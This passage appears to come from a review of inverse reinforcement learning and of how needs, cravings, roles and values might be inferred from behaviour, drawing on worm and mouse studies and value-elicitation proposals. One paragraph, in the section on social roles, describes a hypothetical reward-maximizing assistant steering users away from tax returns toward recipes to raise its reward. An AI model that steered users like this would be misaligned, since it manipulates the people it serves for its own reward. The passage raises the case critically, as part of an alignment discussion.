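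| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal is worth 39 to her when she is very hungry and 3 when she is nearly full. If she is already full, eating it makes her worse off.

Suppose an observer watches her choose between this meal and a film that is always worth 15 to her. She eats at h = 2 and watches the film at h = 8. If the record contains equal numbers of each choice and omits her hunger, a noisy-rationality model with one fixed reward for the meal will assign it a value of 15 too, and will predict a 50% chance of eating on every occasion. With a fixed reward of 39, the model would predict that she nearly always eats, and with a reward of 3, that she hardly ever does.

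The curve of the drive also makes her cautious. Suppose h = 2 and she can choose between 3 units of food for certain and a coin toss for 6 units or nothing. The certain meal is worth 39, and the gamble is worth 30 on average, half of the 60 she would get by winning. An analyst who assumed that every unit of food has the same reward would need to add a separate taste for safety to explain why she refuses the gamble.

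To combine several internal quantities, the theory raises each one's distance from its set point to a power, adds the results and takes a root of the sum. For some choices of power and root, one need can reduce the value of meeting another. Suppose the power is 3 and the root is a square root. A meal that brings Marta's food reserve from 8 units below its set point to 5 below is worth 11.4 if she isn't thirsty, but 6.8 if her water is also 8 units too low. An observer who doesn't know that she is thirsty may conclude that she isn't very hungry. Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have observed this kind of competition between needs in animals.

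Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes these rewards also keeps its drive as low as possible over time, provided that it gives later rewards less weight. Without this discounting, the rewards would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a month of starvation followed by a feast would score as well as a month of regular meals.

A reward for reducing the drive leads to the same choices as a small penalty at every moment, proportional to the drive. The two differ only in when the reward comes, as in the example of the student who could enjoy either the work or the exam. So Marta's choices can't show whether she eats for the pleasure of relief or because hunger is unpleasant.

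The theory improves on one that the psychologist Clark Hull published in 1943. Hull also proposed that animals act to reduce their drives, but his theory could not explain why an animal eats before it is hungry. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, the animal can learn to prepare. They simulated an animal that heard a bell before each spell of cold, and it learned to shiver at the sound, although shivering early made it slightly too warm at first. So if Marta eats a large breakfast before a day without food, her behaviour is consistent with the model.

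In the original version, the internal state stayed the same when the simulated animal did nothing, so the animal could reach its set point once and never eat again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) added reserves that run down continuously and fatigue that forces the animal to rest. An observer of real people also needs to know how quickly reserves run down, so that she can estimate someone's hunger from the time of their last meal.

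### Needs that come first

In the drive model, a good enough film always beats a meal, though at h = 2 it would have to be worth more than 39. A modeller who thinks that hungry people don't trade food for films at all can use *strict priority* instead. Marta then compares her options first by how close they bring her to a threshold, say h = 5, and considers everything else only if two options bring her equally close. Economists call such an ordering lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

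In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022), Alihan Hüyük, William Zame and Mihaela van der Schaar showed how to infer a ranked series of rewards from choices, with examples modelled on cancer treatment and organ transplantation. Their method can identify which aim a person puts first, but that aim may not be a need, since a collector might put his stamps before everything else.

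Strict priority has an odd consequence when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding a food shortage comes first, Marta should give up any amount of anything else to cut the risk of a shortage from 2% to 1%. Hardly anyone lives like that, and people accept a small risk of injury even to cross a busy road to the cinema.

### Needs as limits

Marta may instead rule out every plan that would leave her below the threshold and then pick whichever of the remaining plans she likes best. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers such limits from behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early version by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, assumes that the observer already knows the person's reward function and wants to know what she refuses to do. Their algorithm searches for things that would have earned her a high reward but that she never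 does.

Suppose Marta gets 100 a week. Given what the analyst knows about her tastes, he would expect her to leave less than 80 for food in about half of all weeks. Over ten weeks, she always leaves at least 80. Adding the rule "keep at least 80 for food" to the model doubles the probability of each plan the rule permits, so the ten-week record becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable. This is strong evidence for some limit of that kind.

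But a limit can explain anything that a person never does. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Konwoo Kim and colleagues warned that the method tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. They reduced the problem by using demonstrations of several tasks and looking for a limit that held in all of them. Even then, the limit may come from vegetarianism, the law or a lack of money. If Marta visits the pharmacy with 30 in her purse and leaves without medicine, the algorithm could infer that she has a rule against buying it.

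### Telling the three apart

When Marta can be certain of reaching the threshold, strict priority and a limit imply the same choices, because the options that do best on the first comparison are exactly the ones the limit permits. They imply different choices when she can't reach it or can't be sure of reaching it. The table assumes a threshold of 5 and, in the last row, a limit that allows a 5% risk of falling below it.

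| What the observer changes | Drive | Strict priority | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a larger and larger prize for skipping a meal at h = 2 | She accepts once the prize is worth more than 39 | She refuses every prize | She refuses every prize |
| Offers only half a meal at h = 2, too little to reach the threshold | She eats it unless the alternative is good enough | She eats it whatever the alternative | No plan is allowed, so the model makes no prediction |
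| Raises her food reserve from 6 to 8 | The meal loses most of its attraction | Her need for food makes no difference at either level | Her need for food makes no difference at either level |
| Offers to cut her risk of a shortage from 4% to 1% | She pays a limited price | She gives up anything else to get it | She pays nothing |

The second row covers the people in the greatest need. For them, a strict limit fails in much the same way as the Stone–Geary model does.

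Refusals cannot prove that a need has strict priority, because no experiment can offer an unlimited prize. If the largest prize is worth 100, an analyst can explain every refusal with a drive ten times as steep. Evidence against strict priority is easier to find. A woman who skips lunches to pay for her son's birthday present has put something ahead of her own hunger. Unless the analyst can explain her choice as a mistake, strict priority does not describe her.

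A threshold might still be the right rule for other people to follow. A charity could decide to feed everyone below the threshold before it spends anything on presents, even if the hungry people would sometimes choose the present. The analyst should say whether she is using a threshold to describe how people behave or to decide who should get help first.

### Fed and starved worms

Researchers have mostly tested changing rewards on animals, because an experimenter can control when an animal eats and drinks. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that can sense temperature. They raised some worms with plenty of food and kept others without any, all at 20°C. They then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate without food that was cooler at one end than the other, and tracked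 them for an hour. They used three temperature ranges between 14°C and 26°C.

A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so they described its situation by the temperature and by how fast the temperature was changing. Their behavioural model also allowed for the fact that a moving worm tends to keep going:

P(next situation | current situation) ∝ P₀(next | current) × exp(v(next))

P₀ is the probability of moving to the next situation if the worm carries on as before, and v is the value of being there, which includes the rewards the worm can expect later. The researchers looked for the values that made the recorded paths most probable, penalizing values that differed sharply between similar situations. They fitted the model separately to the fed and starved worms.

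Fed worms valued a steady 20°C most. Below that temperature they valued warming up, and above it, cooling down. Starved worms valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it, and the rate of temperature change no longer helped them find their way. A single reward function for both groups would have mixed attraction with avoidance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted fed worms' held-out movements better than a model with temperature alone. They also compared the patterns they had found in fed worms with 1,000 datasets made by shuffling the temperature records, and the patterns were stronger than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

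Besides being hungry, the starved worms may have learned that there was no food at 20°C. The study shows that the worms' rewards depended on their feeding history, but it can't show how much of the difference came from hunger and how much from learning. Raising worms with food and then starving them at another temperature would help to separate the two.

### Thirsty mice

An animal's needs can also change during one recording. In an experiment whose data several IRL studies have since used, researchers restricted the water of ten mice and let them move freely through a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 127 *nodes*, the points a mouse could move between. One dead end supplied water, but at most once every 90 seconds.

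Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, described the mice's reward as a mixture of maps. Each map assigns a number to every place in the maze. One might give the water a high number, and another the way out. The weight on each map changes gradually, so the model can represent a mouse losing interest in water. But the method requires recordings that resemble one another, and researchers had applied it only to clips of about 20 steps.

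Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, replaced the gradual change with sudden switches. In their model, SWIRL, a mouse is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. They divided the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps, fitted the model to 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

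Three modes fitted best, and Ke and colleagues named them water, home and explore. In the explore mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, arriving at the water was worth 0.7, staying there 0.4 and leaving it 1.0. These numbers make sense for an animal that has just had a drink and can't get another for 90 seconds. A reward that depended only on the current place could not have distinguished arriving from staying.

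Nobody knows a mouse's true reward function, so Ke and colleagues also tested the model on a simulated animal whose rewards they had chosen. The animal moved around a grid of 25 squares, alternating between water and home. The full model recovered its rewards accurately, but versions without memory, or in which location had no effect on switching, did not.

In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) used a small neural network to learn how much of the past matters. Their model, PRISM, found similar modes in the same mice. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, so PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%.

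The comparison may make PRISM look better than it is. As Sheng and colleagues describe it, the network uses the mouse's move at each step to assign a mode to that step, and the model then uses the mode to explain the same move. A real forecast could use only earlier moves. The researchers also tested PRISM on a simulated traveller that became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. PRISM tracked the growing frustration well. It estimated the value of giving up more accurately than a model with a single reward did, but the value of the original goal slightly less accurately.

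*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends this work to mice moving freely outside a maze. It builds changing rewards from pieces of behaviour that an animal repeats, but it checks the recovered rewards only in simpler settings with a fixed list of situations.

None of these models includes a measurement of thirst. "Water mode" is the researchers' name for a reward function with a high value at the water.

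### What a hidden state can hide

A model with a hidden state can fit past choices without predicting future ones. Suppose an analyst sees Marta choose a meal 50 times and a film 50 times. He can label her hungry each time she chose the meal and not hungry each time she chose the film. These labels fit the record perfectly but don't help him predict what she will do tomorrow.

Adding a state also gives the analyst more numbers to estimate. With 10 situations and 3 actions, the reward function had 30 numbers and the policy supplied only 20. If hunger has four levels, the reward function has 120. An analyst who measures hunger can estimate a separate policy at each level, which supplies 80 numbers. If he doesn't measure it, he has one average policy with 20 numbers, plus whatever he can learn from the order of the person's choices. For example, a long run of meals suggests that a hidden state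 lasts for some time.

Testing the model on new data doesn't fully solve this. Sheng and colleagues' score on held-out mouse data improved with every mode they added, from −0.87 with one to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They chose three because the maze has two obvious goals, the gains shrank after the third mode, and they wanted to compare the result with SWIRL. These reasons are reasonable, but the first depends on knowing what the experimenters had put in the maze.

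The hidden modes that PRISM finds don't always correspond to needs. Sheng and colleagues applied it to recordings of robot arms that people operated remotely, and found four modes, which they named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle".

A model can also use a person's history in place of an unmeasured state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers rewards that depend on past events as well as the current situation. Such a model could represent a meal as less rewarding soon after another meal. It would still not distinguish hunger from anything else that recurs on a schedule, such as a lunch break.

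The better remedy is to measure the state or to change it. Ke and colleagues had a partial measurement in a second dataset, in which mice wandered an empty arena while researchers recorded their dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation. SWIRL found five modes. The inferred rewards correlated moderately with the dopamine signal in some modes (0.48 in one and 0.40 in another) but hardly at all in the weakest (0.04).

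Changing an animal's bodily state gives stronger evidence. In an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they turned away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that made them short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although the salty water had never tasted pleasant to them. An IRL model of their earlier behaviour would have given the lever a negative reward and wrongly predicted that they would turn away again.

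A researcher could do something similar with people by giving a random half of them lunch before they choose. She could also change what an action does, for instance by serving smaller meals. She may not have to recover the whole reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can work in a new environment if the data come from sufficiently different environments, even if those data leave some of the reward undetermined.

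People also choose for their future selves, which complicates the model. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even for a time of day when they would probably be full. In the drive model, only their hunger a week later should have mattered. An analyst therefore needs to model how well people foresee their own states, much as Evans and colleagues modelled whether people foresee temptation.

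### A craving fits the equation too

Suppose the analyst succeeds in recovering a drive, but it is a smoker's drive for nicotine instead of Marta's drive for food. If h is the nicotine level in his blood, the set point is 10 and a cigarette adds 3, then a cigarette is worth 39 to him at h = 2 and 3 at h = 8. He will skip a film worth 15 to smoke in the first state, and watch it in the second. Neither his choices nor the model's fit distinguishes his craving from Marta's hunger.

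Laurencon and colleagues list cocaine addiction and alcohol tolerance among the things researchers have used the theory to model. The theory's supporters could reply that some set points are special. Yoshida and colleagues mention an interpretation in which the drive reflects an animal's chances of survival, and nobody needs nicotine to survive. Survival is a good way to distinguish needs from addictions, but the evidence for what people need to survive comes from what happens when they go without it, and the smoker's purchases don't show that.

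Berridge's work explains how behaviour can fail to reflect even pleasure. He calls the pull towards something *wanting* and the enjoyment of it *liking*. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them by tube. But when sugar touched their tongues, they licked their lips as other rats do, a sign that they still liked it. In later experiments, electrically stimulating rats' brains made them eat more without showing more signs of pleasure.

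Berridge and the psychologist Terry Robinson proposed that addiction is an excess of wanting. Repeated use of a drug makes the brain over-sensitive to reminders of it, so craving grows even if the drug gives less pleasure than before. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the drive theory's changing values could model this process. If they are right, the objection becomes stronger, because one equation would cover both hunger and craving.

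| Case | Wanting | Liking | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry woman and a meal | Strong | Strong | Yes |
| A rat without dopamine and its food | Very weak | Normal | Yes |
| A long-term addict and his drug | Strong | Often weak | Usually not |
| The man without symptoms and his medicine | None | None | Yes |

IRL infers rewards from what people and animals pursue, so its evidence is mostly about what they want. In the second and last rows, it would miss the need entirely. A drive model can represent only internal states that affect behaviour, and failing kidneys may not affect behaviour until it is too late.

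People sometimes need what they crave. A heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have dangerous seizures, so he may need medical help to stop safely. Doctors know this from what happens to people in withdrawal.

### Add what happens to people

If a need is a claim about harm, an analyst can estimate it from outcomes. In a hypothetical example, Ana and Tomas can each have a free drug every week for a year, and both skip it every time. An IRL algorithm will infer the same reward for both. But a trial has shown that the drug lowers the risk of serious harm from 2% to 1% for patients like Ana and from 30% to 1% for patients like Tomas. The drug would therefore prevent serious harm to about 1 in 100 people like Ana and 29 in 100 people like Tomas.

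The analyst now has a behavioural model, which estimates what each patient wants, and an outcome model, which estimates what will happen to each patient with and without the drug. The outcome model requires no assumption about how rational patients are, but it does require a fair comparison between those who took the drug and those who didn't, which ordinary medical records may not provide. If sicker patients are more likely to take the drug, the records might show that 8% of those who took it came to harm, compared with 5% of those who didn't, even though the drug protects everyone.

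An analyst who combines the two models into a single score has to choose how much weight to give the reduction in risk. Suppose Tomas and Ana each prefer skipping the drug by 1 unit of reward, and the analyst adds the reduction in risk multiplied by the weight. The score will favour treating Tomas if the weight is more than about 3.4, and treating Ana if it is more than 100. The analyst can't work out the right weight from their choices or from the trial, so it is another normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Whoever sets it also decides how often the system will overrule people, which is why Watkins and Human think a system that determines a patient's needs has far more power than one that offers options.

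Keeping the two estimates separate avoids this and helps a doctor decide what to do next. He has little reason to press Ana, but he should tell Tomas about the 30% risk. If Tomas then takes the drug, he probably refused it before because he didn't know the risk. If he still refuses, the doctor can ask about side effects or other reasons.

A trial can't show which patients needed the medicine, but Human and Watkins point to formulas by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that address part of this problem. His *probability of necessity* is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, given that both happened. When the clinic drew lots for Marta's medicine, 95 of the 100 treated patients kept their kidneys, and about 25 of those would have lost them without treatment. For any one of the 95, the probability that the medicine was necessary is 25/95, or about 26%. This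 calculation assumes, as before, that the medicine never causes kidney failure.

### What changes in the model

A modeller can make some of these changes without the others. For example, a study of snack choices may need only a measure of hunger, while a hospital that allocates a scarce drug needs outcome data above all.

| Standard assumption in IRL | Replacement when needs matter | Evidence required |
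|---|---|---|
| One reward function applies throughout the record | The reward depends on an internal state such as hunger | Measurements of the state, or experiments that change it |
| Enough of one good can make up for the loss of any other | A need may come first below a threshold, or set a limit | Choices with large prizes at stake, and choices when the threshold is out of reach |
| Whatever a person never does is unattractive to her | It may be impossible, or a limit may rule it out | Her money and her real options |
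| The person knows what her actions will do to her | She may not know that going without will harm her | Her choices before and after someone tells her |
| A strong reward shows that something matters to her | It may be a craving, and a need may produce no reward at all | What happens to people with and without the thing |
| The result is one reward function | The result is an estimate of what she wants and another of what would harm her | A separate decision about what to do when they conflict |

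Nobody appears to have published a system that infers human needs by combining IRL with a measured internal state and checking the result against harm, though a hospital or company could have built one without publishing it. The worm and mouse studies inferred rewards, the work on drives is mostly theory and simulations, and the proposals for needs-aware AI include no method for inferring needs. Jensen and Miller came closest by inferring hunger from the share of rice in a household's diet, though they didn't use IRL.

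## Consider other accounts of value: reasons, commitments and social roles

Yusuf is a Muslim who doesn't eat or drink between dawn and sunset during Ramadan. One afternoon he is hungry, but he doesn't eat the sandwiches his colleagues have left on the table. An analyst who models him as having a drive for food would expect him to eat. If she adds a limit, "no food in daylight", she can predict his behavior for the rest of the month, but not what he will do if he falls ill. Need doesn't explain the fast either, because a healthy man would come to no serious harm whether he waited until evening or ate a sandwich.

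If she asked him, Yusuf might say that God commands the fast and that it teaches him patience. Several researchers think an observer should try to learn considerations like these instead of preferences, but they disagree about what the considerations are and how to find them.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are not basic, because a ranking of two options leaves out what was good about the preferred one. An observer who knows the ranking but not the reasons has little basis for predicting how the person would rank a new option.

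On their account, people form preferences by applying concepts such as beauty, honesty or health. Philosophers call these concepts *thick* because they both describe and evaluate a thing. Applying one can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought her closer to it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore divide a decision into three stages. The person first evaluates her options by each concept separately. She then combines the evaluations as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the context. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps.

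An ordinary reward function has to rank one option above another or treat them as equally good. In one example from the literature, a person must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better without thinking that they are equally good.

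An observer could test for such a gap by improving one option slightly. Suppose a woman answers many versions of this question and picks each country half the time. When two offers differ only in the quality of the flat, she takes the better flat 73% of the time, which under noisy rationality with β = 1 means that the better flat is worth 1 unit more to her. If the two countries were equally good, offering the better flat in the first country should raise that country's share from 50% to 73%. If the share stays at 50%, no single scale of value fits her answers.

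The modeller may also have to include past events in her description of a situation, because paying a friend 50 can be keeping a promise or giving a gift, depending on what the payer said last week.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would extend IRL to work backwards through all three stages and so learn people's concepts. They doubt that decisions alone contain enough information, and suggest adding what language models learn about evaluative words from text. They model behaviour using *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, a habit can be a sensible way to avoid planning, and a choice made after long thought is better evidence than a hasty one.

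They think resource rationality may also deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour fits any reward function. It does make the anti-rational reading of Marta implausible, because someone who always picks her worst option is not using her thought well. But to rule that reading out, the analyst has to assume that people are trying to do well, which is another normative assumption, though one most people would grant.

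### What a role requires

A nurse may wake a patient at three in the morning to take his blood pressure because the rules of the ward require it, not because she likes waking people. To interpret what she does, an observer has to know those rules and which of them apply to her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems, which they think should meet the standards of their roles rather than maximize anyone's preferences. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good general assistant would not assume it knows what a person wants. It would help her understand hard choices but leave them to her, let her values change without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm others.

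One argument for this is that rewards can give an assistant an incentive to influence which tasks users choose. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant separately for each kind of task, and the assistant maximizes its total reward over time. If it earns 10 for a recipe and 2 for a tax return, it can increase its total by steering users away from their taxes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that do each task well but have no preference between one series of tasks and another. In 2024 they said it was still unclear how to do this at scale.

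An assistant of this kind would still have to infer what Yusuf wants for dinner, but it would satisfy that preference as part of a job whose limits other people had set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate those limits and agree on standards that nobody could reasonably reject, an idea from *contractualism* in moral philosophy. For instance, copyright holders might be able to veto a chatbot that copies published stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

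Where no agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would fall back on what people would agree to if they negotiated. An observer then has to infer how people would respond to one another's arguments in a discussion that never took place. This could be harder than inferring their everyday preferences, though people may find it easier to agree on a few rules than on how to rank every outcome.

### Coffee for the boss

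In a piece published by Meaning Labs, Joe Edelman objects to cooperative IRL, the game in which a person helps a machine learn what she wants. He describes a woman who makes coffee, or shows a robot how to make it, because she wants to please her boss. The robot can't observe her beliefs about the boss or her position at work, so it may conclude that she values coffee.

Some of the possible explanations would come apart if her circumstances changed.

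| Why she makes the coffee | The boss is away | The boss switches to tea | The boss can't tell who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to drink it | Makes coffee | Makes coffee | Makes coffee |
| She likes looking after the boss | Makes nothing | Makes tea | Makes coffee |
| She wants the boss's approval | Makes nothing | Makes tea | Makes nothing |

A robot that saw all three changes could tell these explanations apart, but it might have to wait years to see them. Cooperative IRL also allows the robot to ask her, so the coffee example is a stronger objection to learning from demonstrations than to cooperative IRL.

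The critique includes two further objections. People's lives are connected, so helping each member of a couple separately may be worse than helping them together. People also grow and revise their beliefs, and a robot that has closely fitted a woman's current reward function will be unprepared when she changes. Edelman proposes using language, because people already talk about reasons and values to work out together what is good.

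### Ask people what they attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present a method that relies on conversation. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. On this definition, wanting the boss's approval to get a pay rise is not a value, but caring about being kind to her might be.

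In their process, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a language model interviews people about a difficult case. In one case, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. The model asks people what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words are supportive or compassionate. If it asked for preferences instead, people would divide over whether the chatbot should recommend an abortion. If it asked for principles, many would offer slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

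The program writes each person's answer on a "values card". Participants then compare cards written for the same case and judge whether one is wiser than another. These judgements form a *moral graph*, in which each link records a case, two cards and a judgement that the second card is wiser. A developer can use the graph to decide which values a chatbot should follow in that case.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023) reports the first trial, which OpenAI funded. In it, 500 people chosen to represent the US population discussed three deliberately divisive questions. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% felt the process represented them well and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even when other participants had not judged their value the wisest. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had told the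 program to treat these women as experts.

This is a high level of acceptance for such divisive subjects, but it measures whether people liked the process, and people also rate flattering chatbots highly. A program that turns someone's hesitant answer into a well-phrased card may make her feel understood even if she has never chosen by the criterion on the card. To find out whether the cards describe people's values, researchers would have to test whether a card predicts what that person does in a new case.

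### Give values a structure

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) places this work in a wider programme. It objects to preferences because they mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. For example, a woman who puts her career before her relationships shows the same preference whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family.

They also object to plain text, such as the written principles that companies give to chatbots. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot told to be helpful could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't settle which is right, because it leaves out how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty.

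Edelman and colleagues call their alternative *thick models of value*. These models restrict what can count as a value or a norm but don't specify which values people should hold. The paper groups the restrictions into four kinds, and an observer would look for something different under each.

| Restriction | Example | What an observer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A value must have the right subject or form | Being a good friend counts, but acquiring wealth does not | Whether the person cares about it for its own sake |
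| It must have a connection to practice | A norm counts if a community accepts it | Who follows it, and how they respond to people who break it |
| It must serve some basic function | Honesty is useful to many people in many situations | Whether it still helps when circumstances change |
| It must improve on an earlier value | Respect for a listener explains when honesty should give way to tact | What was wrong with the earlier value, in the person's own view |

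The last restriction allows an observer to treat some changes as progress. If a society gives up slavery, a record of its preferences shows only that they changed. A model that includes reasons can also show that a more general principle about human dignity supports the change.

These restrictions can exclude too much. The first would rule out a man's lifelong love of making money for its own sake if the designers had listed wealth as merely instrumental. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Moral Graph Elicitation remains their main worked example, so although the proposal identifies the problem well, there is little evidence that its solution works.

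### Infer one value from another

We are sure that even strangers don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, though most people have never shown this by their behaviour. We can infer it because a scorpion threatens other things they value, such as their health. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that machines could likewise infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour.

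His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL algorithm may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding to her. In fact she values it because she expects it to protect her from flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value o has for its own sake. Each Impact term is how much o changes the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own beliefs.

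Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes her risk is 20% without the vaccine and 5% with it. Vaccination cuts her expected loss from 20 to 5, so its impact is 15. If the sore arm is worth −2, the vaccination is worth 13 to her in total. If she thought the vaccine did nothing, it would be worth −2 and she would stay at home.

An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated can also reason backwards, infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict that she will welcome a new flu drug. De Font-Reaulx thinks this matters most for powerful AI systems, which may affect outcomes that have no precedent. Nobody has revealed a preference about a new kind of catastrophe, but anyone who values being alive has a reason to want to prevent it.

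The formula needs a good account of what people believe, which was already the hardest part of inferring preferences. Inferring value from behaviour is also uncertain. If Miriam's employer requires the vaccination, she may be in the same position as the woman making coffee. And an observer who starts with an incomplete list of the things Miriam values for their own sake won't find the missing ones by reasoning from the rest.

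De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief. His example is a person who wants to smoke only because they believe it hardly affects their health. Unlike a model that just assigns a single reward to cigarettes, one that represents why the person values smoking can at least identify the belief that a doctor should correct.

### Learn several values and their weights

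In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) present and test an algorithm that starts from a list of named values and learns two things about them. The *grounding*, which everyone shares, specifies how well each course of action serves each value. A *value system* specifies how much weight one person gives to each value.

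They illustrate this with a driver who has two routes. Higher numbers, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, and the city route is more efficient, but she takes the highway. An observer who ranked her values by her route would put them in the wrong order. Her choice shows only that she gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, because at a higher ratio she would drive through the city.

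The algorithm learns the grounding from experts' comparisons. Experts judge which of two routes is more efficient and by how much, giving a number between 0 and 1. For the city route, which is the more efficient one here, the number would be about 0.57. A neural network learns scores that reproduce the experts' numbers. The algorithm then uses IRL to find the weights that would make sense of a person's behaviour.

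Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against "proximity", which puts saving lives above almost everything else. This simulation has 1,200 possible situations. In the other, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency choose routes through 714 road segments based on Shanghai's road network.

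For the firefighters, the algorithm recovered the weights to within about 0.002, and the learned values ranked more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences correctly. For the drivers, it reproduced every route perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The algorithm returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, because fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel. The learned values still ranked about 95% of random pairs of routes correctly for this driver.

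This is the identifiability problem again, and it is easy to overlook because the weights have readable names. City planners who read the results as a survey would believe that this driver cared about the environment. If they then opened a slow road that saved fuel, they might wrongly expect her to use it.

The experiments were also easier than real life. The simulated people followed the same kind of weighted sum that the algorithm looks for, and the algorithm inferred the weights from their full policies instead of a limited record of what they did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they still have to test the method on real sequences of decisions.

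Smart and colleagues distinguish *monism*, the view that a single value explains the value of everything, from *pluralism*, the view that several things are good in themselves. The algorithm is pluralist when it learns the grounding. But its weighted sum lets enough of one value make up for the loss of another, as a monist would expect. In the model, people also consider their needs only when their values leave two options tied. This is the opposite of giving needs strict priority, and it would describe a starving firefighter badly.

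### Meaning, flourishing and aspiration

Part of the difficulty is that "value" has several meanings. In *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2001), the anthropologist David Graeber distinguished three. In the sociological sense, values are ideas about what is ultimately good or proper in life. In the economic sense, a thing's value is how much people want it, measured by what they would give up for it. In the linguistic sense, a word's value is its place in a system of contrasts with other words.

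Yusuf breaks his Ramadan fast with a date. In the economic sense, its value is a few pence. In the sociological sense, the date is part of his idea of a good life. In the third sense, its value comes from how the first date after sunset differs in meaning from the same date at breakfast in another month. An observer who records only "ate a date" has the data for the first sense but not the other two.

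Other researchers would aim at *flourishing*, a person's life going well as a whole. According to Edelman and colleagues, Alex London and Hoda Heidari define the benefit of AI assistance by people's capabilities instead of their preferences. This lets them distinguish a trivial favour from help with someone's life plans. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores chatbots' answers on seven dimensions, including health, relationships, money, meaning and faith.

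The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which a low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 90 and 10 have an average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. The formula therefore limits how far success in one part of life can make up for failure in another. That limit may well be right, but it is the designers' choice, and someone who gives up some parts of life for the sake of another, such as a monk, might reject it.

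A third possible target is the values a person is trying to acquire. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who do this, such as a student who takes a class to learn to love classical music. If he yawns through every concert, an IRL algorithm applied to his behavior may infer that he dislikes music and attends for some other reward. His own explanation is that he hopes to hear what other people hear in it.

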